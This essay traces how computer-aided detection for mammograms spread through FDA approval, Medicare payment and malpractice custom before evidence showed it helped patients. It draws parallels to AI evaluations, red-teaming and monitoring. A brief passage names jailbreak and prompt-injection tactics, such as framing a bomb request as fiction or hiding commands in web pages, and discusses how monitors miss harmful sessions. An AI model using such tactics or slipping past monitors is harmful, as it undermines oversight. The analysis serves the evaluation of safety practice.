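# How safety tools become required practice before evidence shows they work

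## What a detection aid does and how its worth is measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a radiologist to look at again. Here the term refers to the programs, developed before deep learning, that American clinics used on mammograms, the breast X-rays that can show a cancer before a woman notices a lump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one in 1998. Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Large studies then found that CAD did not improve screening.

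The tools that AI developers use to look for danger in their own systems could also become standard before there is good evidence that they reduce harm. Developers test models for hazardous abilities, pay people to provoke bad behaviour and run software that watches models at work, and governments and customers have begun to ask for all of this. Much of the evidence for these tools concerns whether they find problems. It is harder to measure whether fewer people come to harm because of them, and for computer-aided detection (CAD), evidence on that question arrived after most clinics had bought the software.

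### How a radiologist reads a mammogram with CAD

Screening mammograms are for women with no symptoms. According to the medical reference work StatPearls, fat looks grey on the image and mineral deposits look bright white, and clinics take at least two views of each breast because overlapping normal tissue can hide a small mass. The radiologist looks for masses and for microcalcifications, fine specks of calcium that sometimes accompany an early cancer, and then files the result under a standard category. *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, lists seven categories in its glossary, including 0 (more imaging needed), 1 (negative) and 5 (strongly suggests cancer). If the radiologist sees cause for concern, the clinic recalls the woman, which means asking her to come back for more images and possibly a biopsy.

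Reading screening mammograms is monotonous. Fewer than one in a hundred examinations contains a cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. When it announced the approval, the FDA (1998) estimated that routine American screening missed about 20 cancers for every 80 it found, half because readers overlooked them and half because they looked benign. One remedy is double reading, in which a second radiologist reads the same images. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) describes CAD as a possible substitute for the second radiologist, one that takes less of radiologists' time.

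In the first approved system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, a laser scanned the film into digital form and a computer searched the image for possible signs of cancer. The radiologist read the film in the usual way before seeing the computer's marks, so that the marks could not influence that reading. The radiologist then viewed the marks on a monitor and went back to the film to check for anything missed that needed further tests. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, notes that the FDA requires radiologists to finish their own reading before they see the marks, and that they must not dismiss a suspicious finding because the software did not mark it. The federal regulation on such devices, reproduced in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* by the consultancy Innolitics, describes them as intended to direct a clinician's attention, not to replace the radiologist's review.

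CAD is therefore a detection aid, a tool that points out possible problems to a person who still makes the decision. Its usefulness depends heavily on that person. Marking a real cancer achieves nothing if the radiologist dismisses the mark, and radiologists have to dismiss nearly all marks because most fall on harmless tissue. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they dismissed 97.4% of them. A mark also adds little when the radiologist has already seen the spot and judged it benign. The FDA credited ImageChecker with raising detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency also estimated that ten cancers in every hundred are overlooked, so to achieve that gain, radiologists using ImageChecker would have to catch about eight of those ten, believing the correct mark nearly every time.

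### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. In screening, the relevant flag is a recall, and the recall rate is the share of examinations that lead to one. The base rate is how common the problem is among the cases examined.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 1,843,591 American digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists caught 87.6% of the cancers, correctly cleared 90.2% of the cancer-free examinations and recalled patients after 10.3% of all examinations. Cancer was present in 11,212 examinations, a base rate of 0.6%.

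None of these numbers tells a woman who has just had a recall how likely it is that she has cancer. For that she needs the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of a test's flags that are correct is the number of real problems it flags divided by all its flags, including false alarms. At the American rates, about 61 of 10,000 women have cancer, and radiologists recall 53 of them. Radiologists also wrongly recall 9.8% of the 9,939 women without cancer, or 974. So 53 of the 1,027 recalls are correct, or 5.2%, the same figure that Onega and colleagues counted directly.

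If the same radiologists, working exactly as well, read 10,000 examinations in which 1,000 women had cancer, they would flag 876 cancers and raise 882 false alarms, so about half of their flags would be right. Only the base rate differs from the previous example. Researchers who test a detection aid usually need a set with this many cancers in proportion to its size, because otherwise they would wait a long time to collect enough. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* used 31 cancers among 120 cases, about one in four, whereas ordinary screening has about one in 160.

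That test also shows why sensitivity and specificity need to be considered together. With CAD, 19 radiologists caught 42% of a set of hard-to-detect cancers, up from 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the cancer-free cases, up from 17%. If those shifts carried over unchanged to 10,000 screened women, which is doubtful, the software would find six more cancers and send about 700 more women without cancer for further tests. Some people would accept that trade and others would not, but a maker who advertises only the gain in sensitivity leaves out the extra recalls.

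The number of interval cancers is a measure closer to what women care about. These are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The National Cancer Institute's *interval breast cancer* entry separates "true" interval cancers, which were absent at the last mammogram, from "missed" ones, which were visible on it. Reviewers who went back to earlier films found signs of an abnormality in 16% to 27% of interval cases, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, so better reading could have caught at most that share.

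The count of missed cancers also depends on how long researchers follow the women, so a sensitivity figure should be reported with its follow-up period. American researchers commonly follow women for 12 months, and Onega and colleagues found 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. English women wait three years between screens. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* gives 8 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women and around 3 more before the next appointment. The English numbers would give a sensitivity of 8 out of 11, or 73%, against the American 88%, and at least part of that gap would come from tumours that started growing after the mammogram.

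Professional guidelines tend to recommend measures that clinics can collect quickly. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* covers 11 breast screening guidelines that together recommend 20 quality measures, 15 of which concern accuracy. All 11 guidelines use the recall rate, and 7 use the interval cancer rate.

### The ladder of evidence

The recall rate and the number of known cancers marked are surrogate measures, which stand in for the outcome because they are easier to measure. Outcome evidence shows that using the tool reduces the harm it is meant to prevent, which for mammography means deaths and serious illness from breast cancer. Several steps separate a good result on a surrogate measure from a reduction in harm, and a tool can fail at any of them.

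Fryback and Thornbury (1991) set out the classic version of these steps in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*. Their six levels are the technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, the doctor's thinking, the plan for the patient, the patient's outcome, and the costs and benefits to society. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at higher levels but does not guarantee it. The table below combines the doctor's thinking and the plan for the patient into one level about decisions.

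| Rung | Question about CAD | Question about software that watches an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| It works technically | Does the program mark the same film the same way twice? | Does the software keep up with the traffic? |
| It detects known cases | Does it mark cancers that doctors have already confirmed? | Does it flag harmful sessions that testers have planted? |
| It changes decisions | Do radiologists recall different women because of the marks? | Do reviewers step in where they otherwise would not have? |
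| It improves outcomes | Do fewer women die or fall seriously ill? | Does less harm reach people? |
| It is worth its cost | Do the benefits justify the money and the false alarms? | Would the same effort prevent more harm elsewhere? |

A tool can detect cancers and still barely change readers' decisions. CAD could mark cancers, including some that readers had missed. But in one study that Masud and colleagues summarise, five radiologists read 267 cases with and without CAD, and the marks changed their conclusions in 5 cases (2%) while adding 19% to the reading time. Those changes were too few to show whether patients benefited.

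Changed decisions can also fail to help patients. A mark may lead to a biopsy that finds a tumour growing too slowly ever to cause symptoms. The detection rate goes up, but the woman has an operation she did not need. Finding a tumour that the next routine screen would have caught while it was still just as curable also raises the detection rate, but leaves the patient no better off. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* argues that radiologists often assume treatment will help once a test proves accurate, that this assumption is often wrong, and that research in the field rarely goes beyond the two lowest levels.

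The rarity of missed cancers explains much of this. In 10,000 screening examinations there are about 61 cancers and 8 misses, so a tool that halved the misses would prevent about four. Detecting that difference reliably takes a very large study and years of follow-up, while a reading test on 120 selected films is far quicker.

Some methodologists argue that a new test need not go through every level of the ladder in order. They point out that a trial can measure outcomes directly, and that accuracy data may be enough when a test finds a well-understood disease that doctors can already treat effectively. This is a reasonable objection to treating the ladder as a fixed sequence. The case for relying on accuracy data is weaker for CAD, because it requires good evidence of accuracy in real use, which depends on how radiologists respond to CAD's marks. The ladder is still used for newer software,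 as in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, which adapts it to sort the evidence for 100 commercial AI products.

### Three AI safety tools

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model questions about growing dangerous viruses and grade the answers, or put it in a simulated office where lying would help it finish a task and count how often it lies. They usually do this before release, and someone at the company or in government then uses the score to decide what to allow. The score is a surrogate measure of what happens in real use. A model that scores high on the virus questions may never help anyone do harm, and one that is honest in the simulated office may still lie in a real one.

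In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester may disguise a request for bomb-making instructions as fiction, or hide a command in a web page that the model will read. Some developers use other AI models to generate such attacks in bulk. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign proves much less because nobody knows how many weaknesses there were to find. Without that number, testers can't calculate sensitivity. Any benefit also depends on the developer fixing the weakness and on the fix continuing to work.

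A monitoring tool is software that tracks an AI system in use and flags behaviour for review or blocks it. The tool is often an AI model that reads users' requests, the system's answers or the actions the system takes on a computer. When a human reviews the flags, the tool is a detection aid like CAD, and the formula above applies. Suppose one session in 10,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. When the tool blocks behaviour on its own, no reviewer checks for false alarms before they affect the user.

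### Four ways a practice becomes required

A tool can become compulsory even if no one has shown that it works, and often no law requires it. No statute ordered American radiologists to use computer-aided detection (CAD), for example. A practice is a de facto requirement when no law compels it but an organisation cannot realistically refuse it. This can happen in three ways.

When the law requires something, a legislature or regulator sets the duty and can punish a breach. For example, Onega and colleagues note that screening facilities and radiologists have had to meet minimum quality standards since the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992.

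Payers and buyers can make a tool a requirement by tying money to its use. An insurer may pay more for an examination that includes the tool, or a large customer may refuse to sign a contract without it. Masud and colleagues report that American insurers paid for computer-aided detection (CAD) but not for a second radiologist's reading, so a clinic lost income if it chose the second radiologist over CAD. Payers can also be stricter than regulators. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious disease, notes that manufacturers' submissions to the FDA mostly cover technical performance and accuracy, which may not be enough to persuade an insurer to pay.

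Custom is what most members of a trade or profession do. Trainees learn on the equipment their teachers use, and a clinic without it has to explain why to patients and colleagues. A tool can become customary without anyone ordering its use, and no one in particular is responsible for checking the evidence.

Fear of liability comes from what courts do, or what people expect them to do. After an injury, a judge or jury asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful person or professional. A court may treat custom as evidence of that standard. A radiologist who doubts a tool may therefore use it anyway, because not using it would look bad to a jury if a patient's cancer went unnoticed. Each doctor who reasons this way strengthens the custom and makes it riskier for the next doctor to refuse.

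## How approval and Medicare payment spread mammography software

R2 Technology applied for FDA approval of ImageChecker in December 1997 and received it on 26 June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. R2 chose the agency's most demanding route for medical devices partly for commercial reasons. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reports that the company hoped rivals would have to follow the same route and that those with less money would drop out.

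Approval let R2 sell the machine, but at a list price of $179,500, few clinics bought it. Sales picked up after Congress told Medicare to pay for its use.

### What the FDA saw

The FDA relied on R2's own clinical studies, in which reviewers examined more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of an outside panel of radiology experts. The panel unanimously endorsed ImageChecker, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. At the panel's meeting, William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, said ImageChecker could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for review than radiologists were then identifying.

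About 40,000 routine screens would contain only about 30 missed cancers, so a company that wants to test its software on such cancers tends to start with women who have already been diagnosed with breast cancer. It collects their earlier mammograms that a radiologist read as normal and runs the software on those.

The FDA's summary for MammoReader, a competing system approved in January 2002, describes this method in full. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the text. The agency did not send MammoReader to its expert panel because the application largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. The summary is therefore a reasonable guide to the kind of evidence behind the first approvals, though not to R2's exact numbers.

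MammoReader's maker collected 327 cancer cases in which the woman had an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had read as negative. For each case three radiologists looked at both sets of films, with the written reports in front of them. They decided whether the cancer was already visible on the earlier film and whether they would have recalled the woman if something had drawn their attention to that spot. All three said yes in 53 cases, two of the three in 56, and one of the three in another 56. The company weighted each case by its share of the votes:

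(53 × 1) + (56 × 2/3) + (56 × 1/3) = 109

By this count, a third of the 327 cancers could have been found earlier. Using the same weights, the software had marked the right spot in 75 of those, or 23% of all 327. According to the summary, 23% of these women could have learned of their cancer an average of 14 months earlier.

That conclusion depends on radiologists accepting the correct marks. The three reviewers knew that each woman had cancer and where it was, which a radiologist in a clinic would not know. MammoReader also put an average of 3.3 false marks on each cancer-free examination. The FDA warned in its summary that the 23% may be too high because the reviewers were not blinded, and that the study could not measure how many extra cancers the software would find in women being screened.

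In a separate study of false alarms, ten radiologists each read 300 consecutive routine screens, half with the software and half without. They recalled 15.1% of cases unaided and 18.1% with the software. Three of the ten recalled fewer women with it. Since the software's marks can only add recalls, some of the variation must come from the different films in each half. The FDA judged the overall increase acceptable given the earlier detection.

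The estimates of benefit and harm in that judgment came from different films and different readers. Neither study had radiologists use the software on a screening population and counted both the extra cancers found and the women recalled unnecessarily. In 1,000 screens, a recall rate three percentage points higher means 30 more recalls. Radiologists find about five cancers in 1,000 screens, and 23% of five is a little over one. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of 25 extra recalls for each cancer found earlier, if radiologists believe every correct mark. Neither study followed women to see whether earlier detection changed their treatment or survival.

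The law required the FDA to decide only whether the device was safe and effective for its intended use, which was to point out regions that a radiologist might have overlooked. Software that marks most known cancers can meet that standard. The agency also expected to learn more later. In February 1999 it approved the protocol for a follow-up study of ImageChecker, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*.

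R2's claims became more modest with time. At one point R2 claimed on its label that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could lead to early detection of another 30,500. In February 2002, ten months after Medicare began paying for CAD, the FDA approved new wording, which beudamed's *P970058 S012* quotes. R2 now claimed earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers, and only among women who had been screened 9 to 24 months before.

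Some radiologists had doubts from the start. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging in 1998 that the software was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist." He wondered whether his colleagues would pay $179,500, plus running costs, for it.

### How Congress made Medicare pay

For two years, most clinics did not adopt computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2000 only a handful of institutions offered it on site, according to Oncology News International's *Company Offers Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. Congress had set Medicare's payment for a screening mammogram by law, so it was hard for clinics to recover the cost of extra equipment. Companies that wanted a higher payment had good reason to ask Congress for one.

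In September 2000, members of the House and Senate introduced bills to raise payments for digital mammography, which records the X-ray electronically instead of on film. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* describes the dispute that followed. The head of Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital machine, said his company and GE Medical Systems backed the bills. GE would not discuss its lobbying. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a breast cancer charity, also supported them. Fischer's head said it was better to get payment fixed through Congress, because leaving it to the Medicare agency could take longer and turn out worse.

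The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the bills because they tied payment to a technology that nobody had independently shown to be better than film. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, warned Congress against letting "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decide what was medically appropriate, and offered to work on the question the following year. But supporters had already attached the provision, a very small item, to a Medicare spending package worth $26 billion to $28 billion. The provision became section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act, which passed in December 2000.

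It is harder to say how much of this lobbying was for CAD. Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led a 2010 study of CAD's spread, which Health Imaging's *AIM* summarises. Fenton and his colleagues wrote that CAD manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical and lobbied Congress for it. They added that politicians may have feared seeming to deny women a better test, and that Congress had abolished its own office for assessing technology in 1995. The trade report from 2000 lists no CAD company among the lobbyists, and the dispute it describes is mostly about digital machines. GE had an interest in both CAD and digital machines. In 1998 it was the main investor in an $11 million financing round for R2 and agreed to package ImageChecker with its own digital systems. CAD may have got its fee partly because of a larger campaign.

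Accounts date the start of Medicare payment to 2000, 2001 or 2002 because they refer to different steps. Congress passed the law in 2000. Payment started on 1 April 2001, under instructions in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare. Clinics received $15 on top of the usual limit of $69.23 when they turned a film into a digital image and had a computer analyse it for abnormalities. Those rates were temporary. Screening mammograms moved to Medicare's ordinary schedule of doctors' fees in 2002, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act*, a summary for the medical device industry. Computer-aided detection (CAD) then got its own billing code.

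The fee rose again in March 2003, to $19.13. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) breaks the 2002 fee of $17.74 into $3.26 for the radiologist's work and $14.48 for equipment and other costs, so most of the money went to whoever owned the machine. (The article prints the 2002 total as $17.14, but only $17.74 matches the sum of the two parts and the article's stated increase of 7.8%.)

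Congress had set the first price and the start date, so Medicare officials never had to decide whether CAD helped patients. They might have refused to cover it, as Medicare later did with virtual colonoscopy, a scan for growths in the bowel, after reviewing the evidence. The Institute of Medicine was recommending a stricter approach just as the CAD fee came in. It wanted coordinated clinical trials to inform both FDA approval and insurance coverage of new screening methods, according to AuntMinnie's *Film screen mammography remains gold standard, IOM says*.

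### How fast use grew

Two months after payment began, R2 had about 200 machines at 150 American sites. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001) reported that incentives to buy included payment by Medicare and some private insurers and the promise of earlier detection. By the end of the year other manufacturers were entering the market, and Diagnostic Imaging's *More CAD firms reach market as prospects for adoption grow* (2001) reported that they were enthusiastic about the Medicare decision.

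In a 2010 study, Fenton and colleagues linked cancer registries to Medicare bills and estimated how often women aged 68 to 89 had a screening mammogram read with CAD. The share rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. Medicare paid about $19.5 million for the 2003 readings at $19.13 each, which implies roughly a million examinations.

The growth continued, but the figures people usually quote for it do not all measure the same thing.

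| Year | Share using CAD | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Screening mammograms of Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | The same group |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Screening mammograms in a later Medicare sample, ages 67 to 89 |
| 2008 | 74% | Screening mammograms billed to Medicare |
| 2012 | 83% | Screening mammograms in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of regional registries |
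| 2016 | About 92% | Surveyed facilities that had digital machines |

Fenton's figure for 2001, under 5%, covers only older women on Medicare, though writers often give the same figure for all American screening mammograms. The 2006 figure comes from another study by Fenton's group, which put CAD use in 2001 slightly lower, at 3.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. The 2008 figure probably comes from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), which analyzed national Medicare billing codes from 2004 to 2008. The 2016 survey counted each facility equally, whatever its size, and excluded those still using film. The rise from 83% to 92% is therefore a poor measure of growth between 2012 and 2016.

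One estimate from 2007 looks low compared with the rest. The National Cancer Institute's *Computer-Aided Interpretation of Mammograms* said that radiologists were using CAD to read about 30% of mammograms, half the Medicare share for the year before. California Healthline's *Study*, from the same week, also attributes the 30% to the institute but applies it to mammography centres. The institute may have been repeating an older count, or clinics serving younger women may have been slower to buy CAD. Either way, the Medicare series is the better guide to how fast CAD spread, because it comes from actual bills.

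### Payment or the switch to digital

The timing fits the idea that payment drove the spread. Hardly anyone used CAD during the almost three years it was on sale without a Medicare fee. Within about two years of the fee, more than a quarter of older women's screening mammograms involved it. But payment began across the whole country at once, so Fenton's team had no clinics without the fee for comparison. Use might have grown anyway, because new products often start slowly and then spread quickly. ImageChecker was also getting television coverage by 2001, and competitors were entering the market.

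CAD may instead have spread because clinics were switching to digital mammography. To use CAD with film, a clinic needed a scanner and someone to feed every film through it. A digital machine already produced an image that software could read, so adding CAD took much less work, and a manufacturer could sell the two together. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD enters digital mammography* reports that the FDA allowed GE to sell its digital machine with R2's software. A clinic that was replacing its film equipment anyway might have taken CAD as one more feature.

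This cannot account for the first surge. According to Axis Imaging News' *Buying CAD worth a second look*, Medicare began paying separately for CAD on digital mammograms in April 2003. Before that, clinics could bill for CAD only on film, so most of the rise from 4.8% to 26.9% must have happened on film, where CAD was least convenient. R2 had shipped more than 400 film systems by the time the FDA approved the combination with GE's machine. If some clinics used CAD on digital images before they could bill for it, Medicare's records would have understated its use in those years.

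The switch to digital is a much more plausible explanation for the later growth, from 27% to 74%. Clinics were replacing film in large numbers, and both the fee and the convenience of digital encouraged the use of CAD. The national figures can't separate the two effects. England's screening programme also gave up film, but it kept two human readers and did not make CAD routine, which suggests that digital equipment was not enough by itself. The comparison is loose, because a programme that already has a second reader has less use for software that imitates one.

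In the United States, the CAD fee and the switch to digital machines were linked, because the same law made both more attractive. Section 104 also raised the payment for direct digital mammograms to 150% of the rate for a diagnostic mammogram for the last nine months of 2001. The CAD fee probably got the software into clinics while it was still awkward to use, and the change of equipment then helped spread it to nearly all of them. Radiologists' fear of lawsuits may have contributed to both.

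### What the fee was worth

In 2010 MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010) put the cost of installing CAD at upwards of $100,000. The number of examinations needed to earn that back is the cost divided by the fee:

$100,000 ÷ $20 = 5,000 examinations

$100,000 ÷ $7 = about 14,300 examinations

Medicare paid close to $20 per examination in the years of fastest growth. Private insurers were still paying roughly that much in the mid-2010s, but by then Medicare's fee had dropped to about $7. The ten radiologists in MammoReader's false-alarm study each read about 2,800 mammograms a year on average. At $20 per examination, a clinic with two such radiologists would recover the machine's price after 5,000 examinations, which would take under eleven months. At $7, it would take about two and a half years. The machine might last much longer than that, and once its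 price was recovered, the fee would be income, less maintenance and staff time.

This favourable case assumes that someone pays for every examination. Medicare patients have only about a third of American screening mammograms, so a clinic whose private insurers refused to pay would need about 15,000 examinations to collect 5,000 Medicare fees of $20. The price of the machine also mattered. California Healthline gave a range of $50,000 to $175,000 in 2007, so a clinic would need between 2,500 and 8,750 paid examinations at $20 each to cover it. CAD could easily lose money at a small rural clinic, but it was a safe purchase for a busy one even if it found no extra cancers, because Medicare paid for each use.

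The fee was small for each woman, but by the mid-2010s a common estimate was that CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year. That estimate can be reproduced by multiplying the fee by the number of screening mammograms read with CAD. Americans had 38.8 million mammograms a year, 80% of them were for screening, and 83% of those were read with CAD.

38.8 million × 0.80 × 0.83 = 25.8 million examinations

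At $7 each the total is $180 million, and at $20 it is $515 million. To reach $400 million the average fee would have to be about $15.50. That is almost exactly what comes out if Medicare pays $7 for a third of the examinations and private insurers pay $20 for the rest:

25.8 million × [(1/3 × $7) + (2/3 × $20)] = about $404 million

The estimate is therefore consistent, but it assumes that private insurers paid nearly three times as much as Medicare on average and that the consortium's 83% applies to the whole country. It leaves out CAD on diagnostic mammograms, which Medicare and others also paid for. On these assumptions, Medicare's share would be about $60 million. The ASCO Post reported an estimate of over $100 million in 2013, and the difference probably reflects the higher fees of earlier years.

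### The end of separate payment

In September 2015 Fenton argued in a medical journal that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015). He was responding to the largest study of the software at that time, which had found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. Separate payment ended soon afterwards, though his argument may not have been the reason.

Separate payment for CAD ended through a change in billing codes, not because Medicare decided that CAD was worthless. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, deleted the separate CAD codes at the start of 2017 and wrote new mammogram codes that include CAD "when performed". Medicare used temporary codes with the same meaning for a year and switched to the standard ones in January 2018, which is why some accounts say separate payment ended in 2018. Coding committees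 commonly merge services that doctors nearly always bill together, and by then CAD and mammography were obvious candidates.

Medicare calculates the radiologist's part of the fee in points. A digital screening mammogram had been worth 0.70 points, and CAD added 0.06. The new combined code was worth 0.76, the sum of the two, so clinics were now paid for CAD with every screening mammogram, whether or not they used the software.

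This removed the reward for buying a CAD system, but it gave clinics that already owned one little reason to stop using it, beyond saving on maintenance and reading time. It also ended the best source of data on CAD use. Under the combined code, Medicare's bills no longer show which examinations involved CAD, so the series that starts at 4.8% in 2001 cannot continue past the change.

Programs based on deep learning have since entered the same market. The FDA moved ImageChecker and similar devices into a lower risk class in February 2020, under rules that Innolitics reproduces. Makers must now show that their software helps the people reading the images perform better on measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which is more than the MammoReader studies showed. The rules do not require evidence that fewer women die or fall seriously ill.

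## How custom and fear of lawsuits kept the software in use

Once most radiologists used CAD, a patient's lawyer could cite that against a radiologist who had missed a cancer without using it. The strength of this argument in American negligence law varies by state, depending on whether the courts apply a special rule to doctors.

### How courts treat custom

Peters (2024), a law professor who advised on the recent redrafting of the malpractice rules, writes that in ordinary injury cases, following custom is relevant but does not settle whether the defendant was careless. A factory owner can show that every other factory leaves the same machine unguarded, and the jury may still decide that all of them are careless.

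Doctors have traditionally had a different rule. According to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a doctor must use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and expert witnesses usually tell the jury what normal practice is. One argument for this rule is that jurors know too little medicine to set the standard themselves. The rule protects doctors who do what their colleagues do, whether or not it works, and creates a legal risk for those who skip a customary test because the evidence for it is weak. Moura (2025), in *How the new US malpractice standard puts evidence-based 'reasonable care' over customary practice*, mentions a doctor who followed published guidelines, skipped a customary prostate test, and lost when the patient sued.

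The medical rule has been loosening. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose legal summaries often influence judges, approved a new statement of malpractice law. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, professional custom informs the standard of care under the new statement but does not determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) adds that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and that the statement supports evidence-based guidelines. The institute cannot change state law by itself, and in most states custom still carries great weight and often decides the case.

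A looser rule could have helped a radiologist who refused to use CAD, because she could have defended her choice by citing studies instead of how many of her colleagues did the same. But it also lets a patient argue that a whole profession should have adopted a device sooner. Two well-known court decisions accepted that argument, based on very different evidence.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. In the lawsuits that followed, the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios, on which their crews could have heard the forecast in time. The Second Circuit agreed in *The T. J.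 Hooper* (1932).

Whitney's extract for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces what the court said about the radios. Another tow heading north received the substance of the morning forecast at about noon. Its master, who had also seen his barometer falling, put in at the breakwater, and three more tows followed. The evening forecast was worse, predicting "fresh to strong" winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios, but these belonged to crew members and did not work. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an adequate set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained.

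Lawyers mostly quote the case for Hand's remark that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Hand could have decided the case without that point. In his view, the owner had no custom to rely on, because only one shipping line supplied radios to its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews.

The court could compare tugs in the same waters on the same day, though it had no statistics. Masters who heard the forecast changed their plans and were in shelter when the gale came. The comparison is imperfect, since some of them were partly copying the first tow, and the lost barges leaked and had pumps that failed. Even so, it gave the court some evidence that radios led masters to seek shelter and that sheltering protected their barges. Clinics had no comparable evidence for CAD when they began buying it.

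### The glaucoma test

Barbara Helling saw the same eye doctors for years about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which high pressure damages the optic nerve. She had already lost her peripheral vision and most of her central vision. When she sued, experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because the disease was rare at that age. Helling therefore lost at trial and on her first appeal.

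In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington reversed those decisions. Citing Hand's opinion, the court held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury had only to set the damages. It described the test as "simple," "harmless" and fairly inexpensive, with "no judgment factor involved." One of the defendants had testified that about 1 in 25,000 people under 40 had glaucoma, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. The majority answered that the one person was entitled to the same protection as older people.

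At that rate, doctors would have to test 25,000 younger patients to find one with the disease, even if the test never missed a case. The tests would also raise false alarms, which the majority did not count. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, estimated that about one in ten people with raised eye pressure have glaucoma. They concluded that pressure testing was justified for screening only when combined with a visual field test. The proportion would probably be even lower among younger patients, because far fewer of them have glaucoma. Deciding what to do about a high reading requires judgment, even if taking the measurement does not.

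Three justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Utter wrote that the doctors had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed, and that the court was coming close to strict liability, which is liability without fault. In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a law that tied malpractice to the skill, care and learning that others in the same profession possess. The state's supreme court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule had survived that law, but few courts elsewhere adopted the rule. A radiologist without CAD therefore had little reason to expect a judge to declare her negligent, as the Washington court had done with the doctors in *Helling*. She had more reason to worry about a jury that had heard how many of her colleagues used CAD.

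### What CAD could do for each side in court

In 2005 AuntMinnie quoted Gerald Kolb, a lawyer who ran a consulting firm on the economics of breast centres, on how a radiologist might defend not using CAD. The radiologist could say that it was not worth the money, or cite trials suggesting that it did little for readers like him. "Either way, the jury won't buy it," Kolb said. Richard Anderson, who headed the malpractice insurer the Doctors Company, told AuntMinnie he thought radiologists were in trouble whatever they did, because a jury might blame them for not using a technology that could have found the cancer, or for using it imperfectly.

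Neither man offered data on verdicts. Kolb said CAD was about 97% effective at identifying cancerous areas, and Anderson said it was "proven to save lives," although the studies behind its approval had not measured survival. If a consultant and an insurer believed these claims, jurors might well have believed them too.

In the one appeal court decision known at the time, CAD helped the defence. Diane Gray, who learned in March 2000 that she had breast cancer, sued over a June 1998 mammogram that a radiologist had read as normal. He could hardly have used CAD, because the FDA approved the first system that same month. For the trial, the defence's expert, Michael Ulissey, ran the old film through CAD and told the jury that the software had marked nothing. The jury found for the defence. Gray died in 2003, during the appeal.

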